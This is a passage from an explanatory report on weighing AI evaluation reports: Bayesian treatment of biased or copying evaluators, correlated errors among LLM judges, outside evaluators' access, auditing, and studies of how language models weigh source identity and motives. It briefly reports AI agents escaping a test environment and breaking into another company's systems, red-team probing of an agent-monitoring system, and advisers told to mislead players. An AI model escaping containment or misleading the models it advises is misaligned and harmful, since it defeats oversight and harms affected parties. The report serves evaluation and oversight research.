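If the evaluator is equally accurate on flawed and sound systems, its next "flaw" report has a likelihood ratio of 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6, and raises the reader's probability of a flaw from 0.30 to 0.41. Before checking the record, the reader would have raised it to 0.46.

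A single accuracy figure can hide bias. If three of the ten systems were flawed, a developer who always announced "no flaw" would have been right seven times, compared with the evaluator's six, even though its announcements were uninformative. The reader should therefore keep separate records for flawed and sound systems. Suppose an evaluator flagged 8 of 10 flawed systems and 2 of 20 sound ones. These rates match the sound evaluator's, but the record is short. A reader who initially considered every rate equally likely would estimate the rates at 9/12 and 3/22, a ratio of 5.5 instead of 8. A "flaw" report would then raise the reader's probability of a flaw to 0.70 instead of 0.77. With a record ten times as long and the same proportions, the ratio would be 7.6.

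### Records that mislead

Outcomes usually become known for only some reports, and those are seldom a random sample. Suppose a regulator investigates every system reported as flawed and none of the others. The developer that hides half its "flaw" results will look as good as the sound evaluator, because 77% of the systems each one flags have the flaw. But 21% of the systems the developer clears are flawed, compared with 9% of those the sound evaluator clears.

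Waiting for accidents doesn't solve the problem. If only one missed flaw in ten ever causes visible trouble, and the reader assumes that every system without visible trouble was correctly cleared, the developer's "no flaw" reports will seem to be right 98% of the time when they are actually right 79% of the time.

Checking a small random sample would give a fairer picture. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an independent evaluator re-run 2% of all submissions, including at least one from each organization per cycle. That would catch frequent cheating sooner than rare cheating. An organization that falsified one submission in ten and faced one random check per cycle would have about an even chance of going six cycles without being caught. A re-run also tests only whether someone else gets the same score, not whether the system later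 proves dangerous.

Even a complete record can be misleading if the source reports accurately only when the stakes are low. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 0.20 chance that an evaluator is an opportunist, who reports like the sound evaluator on minor products but always clears a product when a lot of money depends on it. A hundred accurate reports on minor products are equally likely from either kind of evaluator, so the chance stays at 0.20. When the evaluator clears a major product, the reader should lower their probability that it has a problem from 0.30 to 0.14, not to 0.09 as the record alone would suggest. To learn whether the evaluator is an opportunist, they need its record on products where it had as much to lose.

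### Inspecting the data and method

A reader who can see how an evaluator got its result has less need to know who the evaluator is. The reason is conditional independence. Suppose that, given the truth about the flaw and the method used, the data would be equally probable whoever collected them:

P(data | flaw, method, source) = P(data | flaw, method)

If the same holds for systems that are sound, the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the source. The reader might still think one company's systems are flawed more often than another's, but that affects the prior, not the weight of the report.

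When the developer that hides half its "flaw" results reports "no flaw", the reader's belief that the system is flawed falls only to 0.21. If the developer publishes a complete log showing that the test came out clean, belief should fall to 0.09, as it would for the sound evaluator. A complete log also helps a distrusted critic. A "flaw" report from the critic who turns half of all clean results into "flaw" raises belief to only 0.41 on its own, but to 0.77 if the log shows that the test flagged the system.

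The source's identity still matters for anything the reader can't check in the log. The developer may have run the test five times and published the log of one clean run, in which case the reader should stop at 0.22. It may have tested a different version from the one it sells, or invented the data. If the reader sees a 5% chance that the developer fabricated a clean log, belief should fall to 0.10. At 30%, it should fall to 0.17. A reader who can rerun the test on the product can set these suspicions aside, because the new result doesn't come from the developer.

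Published reports on AI models rarely allow this kind of inspection. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a list of details that reports on chemical and biological tests should include. The developers gave many of these details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports. Reuel and colleagues found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. For agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps, no result included the evaluation plan or the limits set on the model. In these cases, readers may have little to rely on besides the developer's reputation.

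### Agreement between evaluators

A second report is weaker evidence if its evaluator sometimes copies the first. If two sound evaluators test a system independently and both report "flaw", their likelihood ratios of 8 multiply to 64, and the reader's belief that the system is flawed rises from 0.30 to 0.96. If the second evaluator instead skips the test half the time and repeats the first one's report, it will follow a first report of "flaw" with another for 90% of flawed systems (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 55% of systems without a flaw (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). The second report then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.64, and the two reports together raise the reader's belief to 0.85.

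| How often the second evaluator copies | Belief after two "flaw" reports |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.96 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.90 |
| Half the time | 0.85 |
| Always | 0.77 |

The possibility of copying weakens the evidence from agreement but not from disagreement. If the second evaluator reports "no flaw" after the first has reported "flaw", it can't have copied, so its report keeps its full likelihood ratio of 0.22 and lowers the reader's probability of a flaw to 0.43.

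Evaluators who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. Two laboratories that use the same test set will both be misled by a faulty question in it, and two that assume a flaw would show up in short conversations will both miss one that appears only in long ones. Sharing a funder can be worse. Suppose a campaign group has a 0.20 chance of telling every evaluator it funds to report "flaw", and the evaluators otherwise report as the sound evaluator does. The table compares this case with one in which each evaluator has a different funder and each funder has the same chance of interfering.

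| Evaluators, all reporting "flaw" | Belief, separate funders | Belief, one shared funder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.38 |

When the evaluators share a funder, belief that the system is flawed falls after the third report, even though every evaluator flags it. An honest evaluator misses one flaw in five, so ten honest evaluators would all flag a flawed system only 11% of the time. If the funder had told them to flag it, all ten would do so every time. Unanimity is therefore evidence of such an instruction, while one dissenting report would rule it out.

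People seem to recognize this kind of dependence. In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) asked 100 people about an unlikely event, a stock market crash within six months, then showed them predictions from three economists who were all certain it would happen. Participants trusted the first economist less after reading the prediction, but their trust rose again when the other two agreed. It fell once more when they learned that all three had studied at the same school and used the same models.

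### Two sources or one source twice

Most philosophers of science accept that varied evidence for a claim confirms it more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal. *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) reviews a series of models in which this sometimes fails. Bovens and Hartmann found the first such cases in their model, where an unreliable source reports at random.

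Suppose the reader's trust in each source is 0.20 and a random source would report "flaw" only 10% of the time. One "flaw" report raises the reader's probability of a flaw from 0.30 to 0.60. A matching report from a second, independent source raises it to 0.84, but a matching report from the same source raises it to 0.92. A random source would report "flaw" twice in a row only 1% of the time, so the repetition is strong evidence that the source is reliable. With the earlier figures, a trust of 0.60 and a random source that reports "flaw" half the time, two reports raise the probability to 0.87 if they come from independent sources and 0.75 if they come from the same source.

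The philosopher François Claveau objected that a faulty instrument is more likely to get stuck on one answer than to give random ones. If an unreliable source is stuck, a second "flaw" report from it adds nothing. In the first example, the reader's probability would stay at 0.60 after a second report from the same source, but would still reach 0.84 with reports from two sources. In Claveau's model, two fully independent sources always provide more confirmation than one source does.

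Claveau also claimed that making two partly dependent sources slightly more independent could weaken their joint support. Landes argues that this result came from an inconsistent measure of independence, and that the new counterexamples disappear with a simpler measure. The older counterexamples remain, and they also occur in a model by Barbara Osimani and Landes in which reliable sources make occasional errors and unreliable ones favor the hypothesis, as a sponsored laboratory might.

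The dispute therefore depends on how a bad source behaves. An evaluator with a fixed bias is more like Claveau's stuck instrument, so a reader should prefer a report from a second evaluator to a second report from the first.

### Estimating errors without known answers

If several evaluators have rated the same systems, a reader can estimate each evaluator's accuracy without knowing which systems are flawed. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for this in 1979. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes its central idea as treating the true answer as a hidden variable. The calculation can start with the majority vote on each system as a provisional answer. It estimates each evaluator's error rates from those answers, then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability that each system is flawed, giving more weight to the more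 accurate evaluators. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

A simplified case shows why agreement alone can reveal accuracy. Suppose raters A, B and C each do better than chance, err equally often on flawed and sound systems, and make their errors independently. A and B agree on 74% of systems, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. For each pair, doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Under these assumptions, each of those numbers is the product of two raters' scores, where a rater's score is twice their accuracy minus 1. A's score is therefore:

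√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.80

So A is right 90% of the time. The same arithmetic gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

The method fails if raters share their errors. Suppose A is right 90% of the time and B 80%, and C copies B. B and C then agree on every system, while A agrees with each of them on 74%. The method therefore estimates B and C's accuracy at 100% and A's at 74%, ranking the best rater last because it counts C's agreement with B as evidence that both are accurate.

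Researchers have measured how much this matters when language models judge other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of the pairs right, slightly less than a simple majority vote of the models (72.0%). On another dataset, it did slightly better than the vote (89.5% against 88.7%).

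Kohli converts shared errors into a number of effectively independent judges. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nine judges' errors had a correlation of 0.391, so together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would provide less than 2.6 independent judges would. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

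Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three developers. Each chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models made different mistakes. But the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three judges. The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, and doesn't predict whether the majority will be right.

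Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), taking five votes from a small model instead of one raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. A beta-binomial statistical model that allowed for correlated errors predicted the accuracy of such pooled votes far better than one that assumed independence. On one dataset, its typical error was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 under independence.

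The practical remedy is to find out the right answers for a few cases. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set of such cases to measure both the judges' accuracy and the mistakes they share. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that using the answers to correct the whole panel usually works better than using them to pick the most accurate judges. Both proposals rely on a track record, which Dawid and Skene's method was designed to do without.

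### Who reports on AI models

Dawid and Skene's method needs several evaluators to rate the same systems, but nearly every public result on an AI model comes from only one party, usually someone other than the developer. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. These shares probably understate how much readers depend on developers, because their collection draws heavily on public leaderboards, and a developer's own report is often what a buyer sees first.

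Those reports contain little outside evidence. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Twenty-two took some or all of their scores for competing models from other reports, while eight gave results from rerunning every compared model under one set-up. Copied scores create the dependence described above, since the same figure in three reports may come from a single measurement.

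A report signed by many institutions can also rest on one set of tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues studied three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore's institute ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide that other institutes used to label the answers. A fault in that platform or guide could have affected the results in every language. Kenya and Canada contributed translation, labeling and analysis, but have no documented role in running models in any of the exercises.

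### What outside evaluators can see

An honest outsider with poor access can provide weaker evidence than a biased insider. Suppose an outside evaluator never lies but can only send questions to the model. It detects 30% of flawed systems and has the usual 10% false-alarm rate. Its "no flaw" report lowers the reader's probability that the system is flawed from 0.30 to 0.25. A "no flaw" report from the developer that hides half its "flaw" results lowers that probability from 0.30 to 0.21, because the developer's test is much better.

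*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that companies typically give outside evaluators limited access to models, limited technical information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside tests have used an API, which lets evaluators send requests to a model but not see the systems around it.

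In March 2026, one employee of the evaluation organization METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

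The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unfavorable findings, and the evaluators would state whether any removal affected their conclusions. That statement would help readers judge whether a gap in the report hides a flaw or a trade secret.

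### What auditing would add

Even when evaluators have access, a developer can influence which reports appear. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can largely determine the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Suppose a developer can hire up to three sound evaluators in turn and publish the first clean report. About 49% of flawed systems would then get a clean report, and that report would lower a reader's belief that the system is flawed only to 0.17, even though no evaluator had lied. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent this kind of shopping. They also propose disclosing financial ties, imposing waiting periods on staff who move between auditors and developers, and paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

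They also define four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an auditor had to take on trust. Current practice reaches the first level at best. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It would give auditors more confidential information and extend their work from single models to the whole company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

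Illinois's SB 315 already requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules on managing catastrophic risks. Such an audit can establish that a company followed its procedures, but a company that follows weak procedures perfectly can still release a flawed system.

Auditors need track records too. Brundage and colleagues call for published assessments of audit quality and for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. To estimate how often auditors miss a flaw, such a body would have to re-examine a random sample of the systems they cleared as well as those they flagged.

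## How language models weigh the identity and motives of a source

A language model that reads an evaluation report usually sees who wrote it. Researchers can measure how much the name affects the model's response with a source-swap test, in which they show the model the same report under different names and compare its responses. If the responses differ by more than the model's normal variation, the name caused the difference.

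The change may still be correct, because a "flaw" report is stronger evidence from the sound evaluator than from the critic, who reports "flaw" for half of all clean results. A model that gave the same answer in both cases would be ignoring the critic's error rate. A label effect is unwarranted only if the model gives the label more weight than its information about accuracy justifies. Few researchers have measured how accurate the labeled sources are. Without such measurements, they can identify an error only if a model's responses contradict each other or the prompt shows how accurate each source has been.

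### Opinions attributed to people from different countries

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports a source-swap test on opinions. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten attributions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One attribution gave no author, and the others named "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

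With no author given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of a rating model with a writing model. It fell for all four raters when the author was "a person from China", and DeepSeek's fell furthest, by 6.2 points. The effect was much larger for statements on international politics:

| Model | Change in agreement for "a person from China", compared with no author |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
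| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

Attribution had no visible effect on environmental topics. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed about one point more with people from China than with an unnamed author, and one to two points less with Americans. Attributing a statement to an unspecified language model changed average agreement by less than one point.

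DeepSeek scored a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 scored a statement supporting universal public healthcare at 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", explaining that the statement didn't fit the American system. Germani and Spitale argue that the models go wrong by expecting people to share their country's official position and then judging the statement by it.

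Nationality can be evidence about what a speaker knows or wants, but these ratings moved in the wrong direction. Someone who contradicts their own government usually has less to gain, much like a developer who admits a flaw, so their statement deserves at least as much weight as the same one from a stranger. Suspecting that the attribution was false would not justify a rating of 0% either, because ignoring the attribution would return the Taiwan statement to about 85%. The 0% makes more sense if the model was judging whether a person from China would typically say this. In that case the model misread its task, and its view of the speaker's reliability may have played no part in the rating.

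The experiment can't show that labels made any model less accurate, because many of the statements were opinions with no agreed right answer. The models also started so close to full agreement that a label could lower their ratings much more easily than raise them.

### The same text from different outlets

Journals and news outlets have reputations that may reflect their accuracy. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve mostly small models from six developers, including GPT-4.1-Mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model saw two texts with the same meaning under different source names and was asked which was better, for example which news story met higher journalistic standards. The larger models had stronger preferences and tended to rank the sources in a similar order, while the smallest Llama and Qwen models had only weak preferences.

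Some of these preferences matched the source's expertise. When recommending papers for a seminar, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

A figure such as 96% measures how consistently models prefer a source, not how much more they trust it. If a reader has to pick between two equivalent texts, even a tiny difference in reliability is a reason to pick the more reliable source every time. For example, a reader who thinks 91% of one journal's findings hold up, and 90% of another's, should choose the first journal in every pair.

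News stories with different content are a harder test. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same news, and asked models to choose one of three articles on each event. Most models preferred the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted noticeably with the names, and models still selected right-leaning stories labeled with the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

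The names therefore outweighed some of the differences in content, which may or may not have been a mistake. An outlet's record of accuracy matters because a reader can seldom verify a news story from its text alone. Khan and colleagues did not measure that record, and an outlet's political leaning is a poor substitute for it.

The models contradicted themselves, which is an error however accurate the sources are. They often judged the prestige of an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since then. The two descriptions contain the same information, so at least one of the responses must be wrong.

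Other inconsistencies are easier to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues suggest that the model failed to connect the two. But anyone can register a handle that resembles a famous name, so some extra caution is reasonable.

### A label set against a track record

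Researchers can settle whether a label effect is an error by including each source's track record in the prompt. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) did this with eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in mid-2024. Each prompt listed ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm on the same cases, such as whether patients had heart disease, along with the true outcomes. One predictor had been right nine times out of ten and the other five times. The model had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right.

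The human and the algorithm were the better predictor equally often, so a model that followed the records would have bet on each half the time. The models favored the algorithm in all six tasks. They bet on it about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would commit another crime. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the model was significantly more likely to identify the better predictor when that predictor was the algorithm, and in three the opposite was true. When the researchers relabeled both predictors as algorithms, the models as a group showed no consistent preference, so the original labels probably caused the bias.

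Only a very strong prior belief would justify betting on the algorithm despite its worse record. A reader who initially considers every accuracy equally likely would estimate the human's accuracy at 10/12, or 0.83, after nine correct predictions out of ten, and the algorithm's at 6/12, or 0.50, after five out of ten. To prefer the algorithm, the reader would instead need to start with the equivalent of at least 29 earlier cases in which such algorithms had been right 95% of the time. The prompt contained no such evidence, and 95% would be a remarkable success rate for predicting crime.

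Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their regression results imply the following rates of correct bets on a typical task:

| Better predictor | Smaller models, 2024 | Larger models, 2024 | Smaller models, 2026 | Larger models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 78% | 97% | 98% | over 99% |
| Human expert | 31% | 68% | 93% | 96% |

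In 2024, smaller models bet on the algorithm more than two-thirds of the time when the human was the better predictor. By 2026, models of both sizes nearly always bet on the predictor with the better record, and the remaining advantage for algorithms was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). However, the prompt listed every prediction next to its outcome, and readers of evaluation reports seldom have such a clear record.

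### Ratings that don't match choices

In a separate experiment, Bo and colleagues asked the same eight 2024 models directly how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm. Each model rated both on a scale from 1 to 100 for 27 tasks, with no information about past performance. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points, although most had favored the algorithm in the betting experiment.

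The ratings may be reasonable on their own, because the prompt named a relevant specialist for each task, such as a cardiologist, but described the alternative only as "an algorithm", which could mean almost anything. The gap narrowed when the researchers called the alternative an expert algorithm and widened when they called it an LLM agent.

The ratings are harder to reconcile with the bets. The human and the algorithm had equally good records across the whole experiment. A good record from the algorithm could change the mind of a reader who first trusted the human more, but equal records can't explain why the models favored the algorithm overall. The question format might explain it, since one experiment asked for a rating and the other for a bet. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the experiments hard to compare directly.

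The pattern reversed in the newer models. All six rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance, although only GPT-5 rated it significantly higher on average. They favored algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets. Conclusions about whom language models trust can evidently become outdated within 18 months.

Khan and colleagues also found that models' stated preferences did not reliably predict their choices. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to prefer news sources with fewer followers on X, but when choosing between stories, it tended to favor those from sources with more. Researchers who want to learn how a model will treat an evaluator's reports therefore need to give it reports to weigh, not just ask how much it trusts the evaluator.

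### Incentives

A source's motives can matter more than its identity because they help a reader predict when the source will mislead. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models take motives into account. It compared the language models' judgments with a rational model of vigilance, a Bayesian calculation of how much weight advice deserves given the adviser's intentions and incentives. The likelihood ratios calculated earlier for a developer with something to sell have the same purpose.

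*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language models tracked the rational model closely in controlled experiments, with a correlation above 0.8. The correlation was much lower for affiliate advertising from YouTube videos, in which speakers promote a product for a share of the sales. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, a third-party summary by AI Paper Notes, reports that it was below 0.2 and that a simple change to the prompt raised it to 0.31.

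Even a high correlation doesn't show that models discount by the right amount. Suppose "flaw" reports from three sources should raise a reader's belief from 0.30 to 0.77, 0.53 and 0.41. A reader who always moved half as far would end up at about 0.54, 0.42 and 0.36. These answers would correlate perfectly with the correct ones, because the differences between them stay in proportion. But the reader would have underreacted to every report.

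The drop on real advertising may occur because a real advertisement can surround the speaker's incentive with a long, friendly account of the product, while an experimenter can state it in one sentence. The improvement from a better prompt fits this explanation. The explanation is incomplete, though, because in other experiments models' estimates barely changed even when a source openly declared a conflict of interest.

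### Advice that the model could check

Robinson and colleagues studied how models respond to advice from a source that may want them to fail. They used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck. Five models played ten small puzzles, alone and with advice from another model. The advisers knew the solution, and the researchers told them either to help the player or to make it fail. In some games with a hostile adviser, the researchers warned the player that the adviser might be trying to mislead it. In the other games with advice, they told the player only that the advice might or might not be useful.

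On average, players solved 72% of the puzzles alone, 88% with helpful advice and 37% with unannounced hostile advice. Robinson and colleagues also calculated a vigilance score, which rises when a player succeeds by following good advice or resisting bad advice, and falls when a player fails despite good advice or because of bad advice. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and excludes games where the advice could not have made a measurable difference.

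| Player | Puzzles solved alone | Vigilance without a warning | Vigilance with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |

Skill at the game did not protect a player from bad advice. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast could both solve nearly every puzzle alone, but GPT-5 was the most vigilant player and Grok the least. When warned, GPT-5 and Gemini did about as well against hostile advisers as they did alone, but Grok still did significantly worse.

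Whether following the advice was a mistake depends on how often the player would succeed without it. Suppose, for simplicity, that following a helpful adviser guarantees success and following a hostile one guarantees failure. Grok, which succeeds 98% of the time alone, should then follow advice only if it thinks the chance that the adviser is hostile is below 2%. That estimate would be hard to defend after an explicit warning. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeds only 28% of the time alone, so it could reasonably follow the advice unless it thought the chance of a hostile adviser was above 72%.

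Players that could solve a puzzle alone wrote more reasoning when they resisted hostile advice and generally less when they gave in to it. When they gave in, they may have saved effort by accepting the adviser's plan when they should have checked it. Readers of an evaluation report risk a similar mistake if they could inspect the data but rely on the conclusion instead.

Hostile and helpful advisers gave different advice, so this was not a source-swap test. The results reflect both the ability to suspect an adviser's motives and the ability to notice a bad move. They also come from ten puzzles in a single game.

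### Instructions about how to treat a source

Warnings and other instructions sometimes change how a model treats a source, but not reliably. In the AllSides experiment, Khan and colleagues told models not to favor any news source. The instruction had little effect, and in some cases increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. In Robinson and colleagues' game, a warning greatly improved Gemini's vigilance but left DeepSeek's and Claude's almost unchanged.

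Models responded better when the instruction named a factor to prioritize. In another of Khan and colleagues' experiments, models chose between sellers of the same product on Amazon. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time when told to prioritize price, up from 48%, and the fastest 69% of the time when told to prioritize speed, up from 54%. It may be easier for a model to give extra weight to a stated factor than to ignore a preference that the prompt never mentions.

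Users who want a model to disregard a source's name can remove it before the model reads the text, but they also lose any useful information the name provides. Suppose a "flaw" report is equally likely to have come from the sound evaluator or from the critic who reports half of all clean results as "flaw". Without a name, the report has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.325, or 2.6, and raises the reader's probability of a flaw from 0.30 to 0.53. With the name, that probability would have been 0.77 for the evaluator or 0.41 for the critic. Removing names is therefore most useful when the model's preferences among sources have little to do with accuracy.

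### The stage of training that changed the response

A language model could develop a preference for certain sources at any stage of its training. It first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. Developers then turn this into an assistant through post-training. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations, and then train it further on comparisons between better and worse answers or on other feedback.

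Khan and colleagues found some evidence that post-training affects which sources a model prefers. Two models built on the same Llama base model had markedly different preferences. The amount of text about each source did not explain the models' rankings. They counted how often outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. Fox News had a high count but a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings.

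In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) traced one such effect to a particular stage. They took claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated, presented them to models as social-media posts by invented authors, and asked whether the posts were true. They compared the responses to posts attributed to people in service or manual jobs, such as a line cook, with the responses to posts attributed to accountants, executives and physicians.

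The researchers tested six families of models before and after post-training, with 1,792 claims, and excluded one family that failed a validity check. Doubt about authors in lower-status jobs increased reliably after post-training in only two families, OLMo-2 32B and Tülu-3 70B. The increase was about 0.8 percentage points for claims that the model rated about as likely to be true as false. Both families were post-trained with versions of Tülu-3, an openly published procedure. Meta's own post-trained version of the base model used for Tülu-3 70B showed no increase. The increase therefore came from the Tülu-3 procedure, not from the base model or post-training in general.

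An effect this small could easily be an accident of training. AlDahoul and Zaki found that post-training also changed how models responded to irrelevant details in an author's profile, such as a favorite color, a star sign or a pet. They counted a change in the effect of an author's job only if it was larger than the changes for these irrelevant details. In OLMo-2, the effect had already appeared in two earlier runs, one with 1,000 of these claims and the other with the remaining 792. The six-family test reused the claims with new author profiles.

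OLMo-2's base model was slightly more likely to call a claim true if the author had a lower-status job. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, a lower-status job made the model slightly more likely to call the claim false, and later training stages didn't undo the change. The researchers could read the author's job from the model's internal activity almost perfectly at every stage, so training had changed how the job affected the answer rather than how well the model detected it.

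The author's job changed the model's final verdict from true to false, or the reverse, in only about 2% of comparisons. In the base model, these changes favored lower-status authors by 0.9 percentage points, and after training they were almost evenly balanced. Training therefore mostly removed a leniency toward lower-status authors from the verdicts, while the new suspicion appeared only in the probabilities behind them.

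A person's job might be evidence about some claims, as when a physician writes about medicine. AlDahoul and Zaki assigned jobs at random, so within the experiment the jobs were unrelated to whether the claims were true, but the model had no information showing this. Even so, the effect can't have been right both before and after fine-tuning, because the same kinds of jobs and claims moved the model in opposite directions.

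The change probably didn't come from learning how accurate people in these jobs are. In the 866,138 conversations used for fine-tuning, the researchers found only 57 claims attributed to someone with a named lower-status job. They found no single source of data that taught the model to doubt such people, and suspect that the cause is spread across many examples. To find the cause, they would need to repeat the fine-tuning with some of the data removed.

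Not every label effect varied with the training procedure. In a secondary analysis, AlDahoul and Zaki labeled authors as proud Democrats or proud Republicans. Post-training increased doubt about Republicans relative to Democrats in both models built on Meta's base model, even though they were trained with different procedures. It had the opposite effect in OLMo-2.

In October 2026, they also tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None was more suspicious of authors in lower-status jobs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more lenient towards them by 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the differences for the other models were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

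All seven models did respond to an author's track record, which is a much better reason for doubt. For the six that gave ratings, two earlier posts rated false raised the estimated chance that the new claim was false by between 1.3 and 7.0 points. To judge whether that was enough, researchers would need to know how sure each model was of the claim before it saw the author, because a model that already recognizes a claim should change its estimate less. For a reader with the mild initial trust used earlier, beta(2, 1), the two false posts would lower the estimated share of the author's posts that are true from 0.67 to 0.40. If the reader knew nothing else about the claim, its chance of being false would rise by 27 points. If the content alone favored "false" by 19 to 1, the same record would raise that chance only from 90% to 97%.

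## Whether language models resist results that go against what they expect

Suppose a language model reads a "flaw" report from the critic who reports "flaw" for half of all clean results. The model raises its probability of a flaw from 0.30 to 0.32, but the report warrants raising it to 0.41.

The model could have updated too little for any of three reasons. It may give too much weight to its earlier estimate, in which case it would underreact to the same report from anyone. It may favor the company that built it, in which case it would accept the report if the system came from a competitor. Or it may assume that critics are hostile and dismiss the report on that basis, in which case it would accept the same report from a public institute. Only the third reason concerns the evaluator, and evidence for one reason is not evidence for the others.

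### Beliefs that drift during reasoning

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the martingale property, which rules out predictable changes of belief, into a measurement. They had a second language model read each step of a model's reasoning and rate the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. They then fitted a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = M × belief before the change + constant + error

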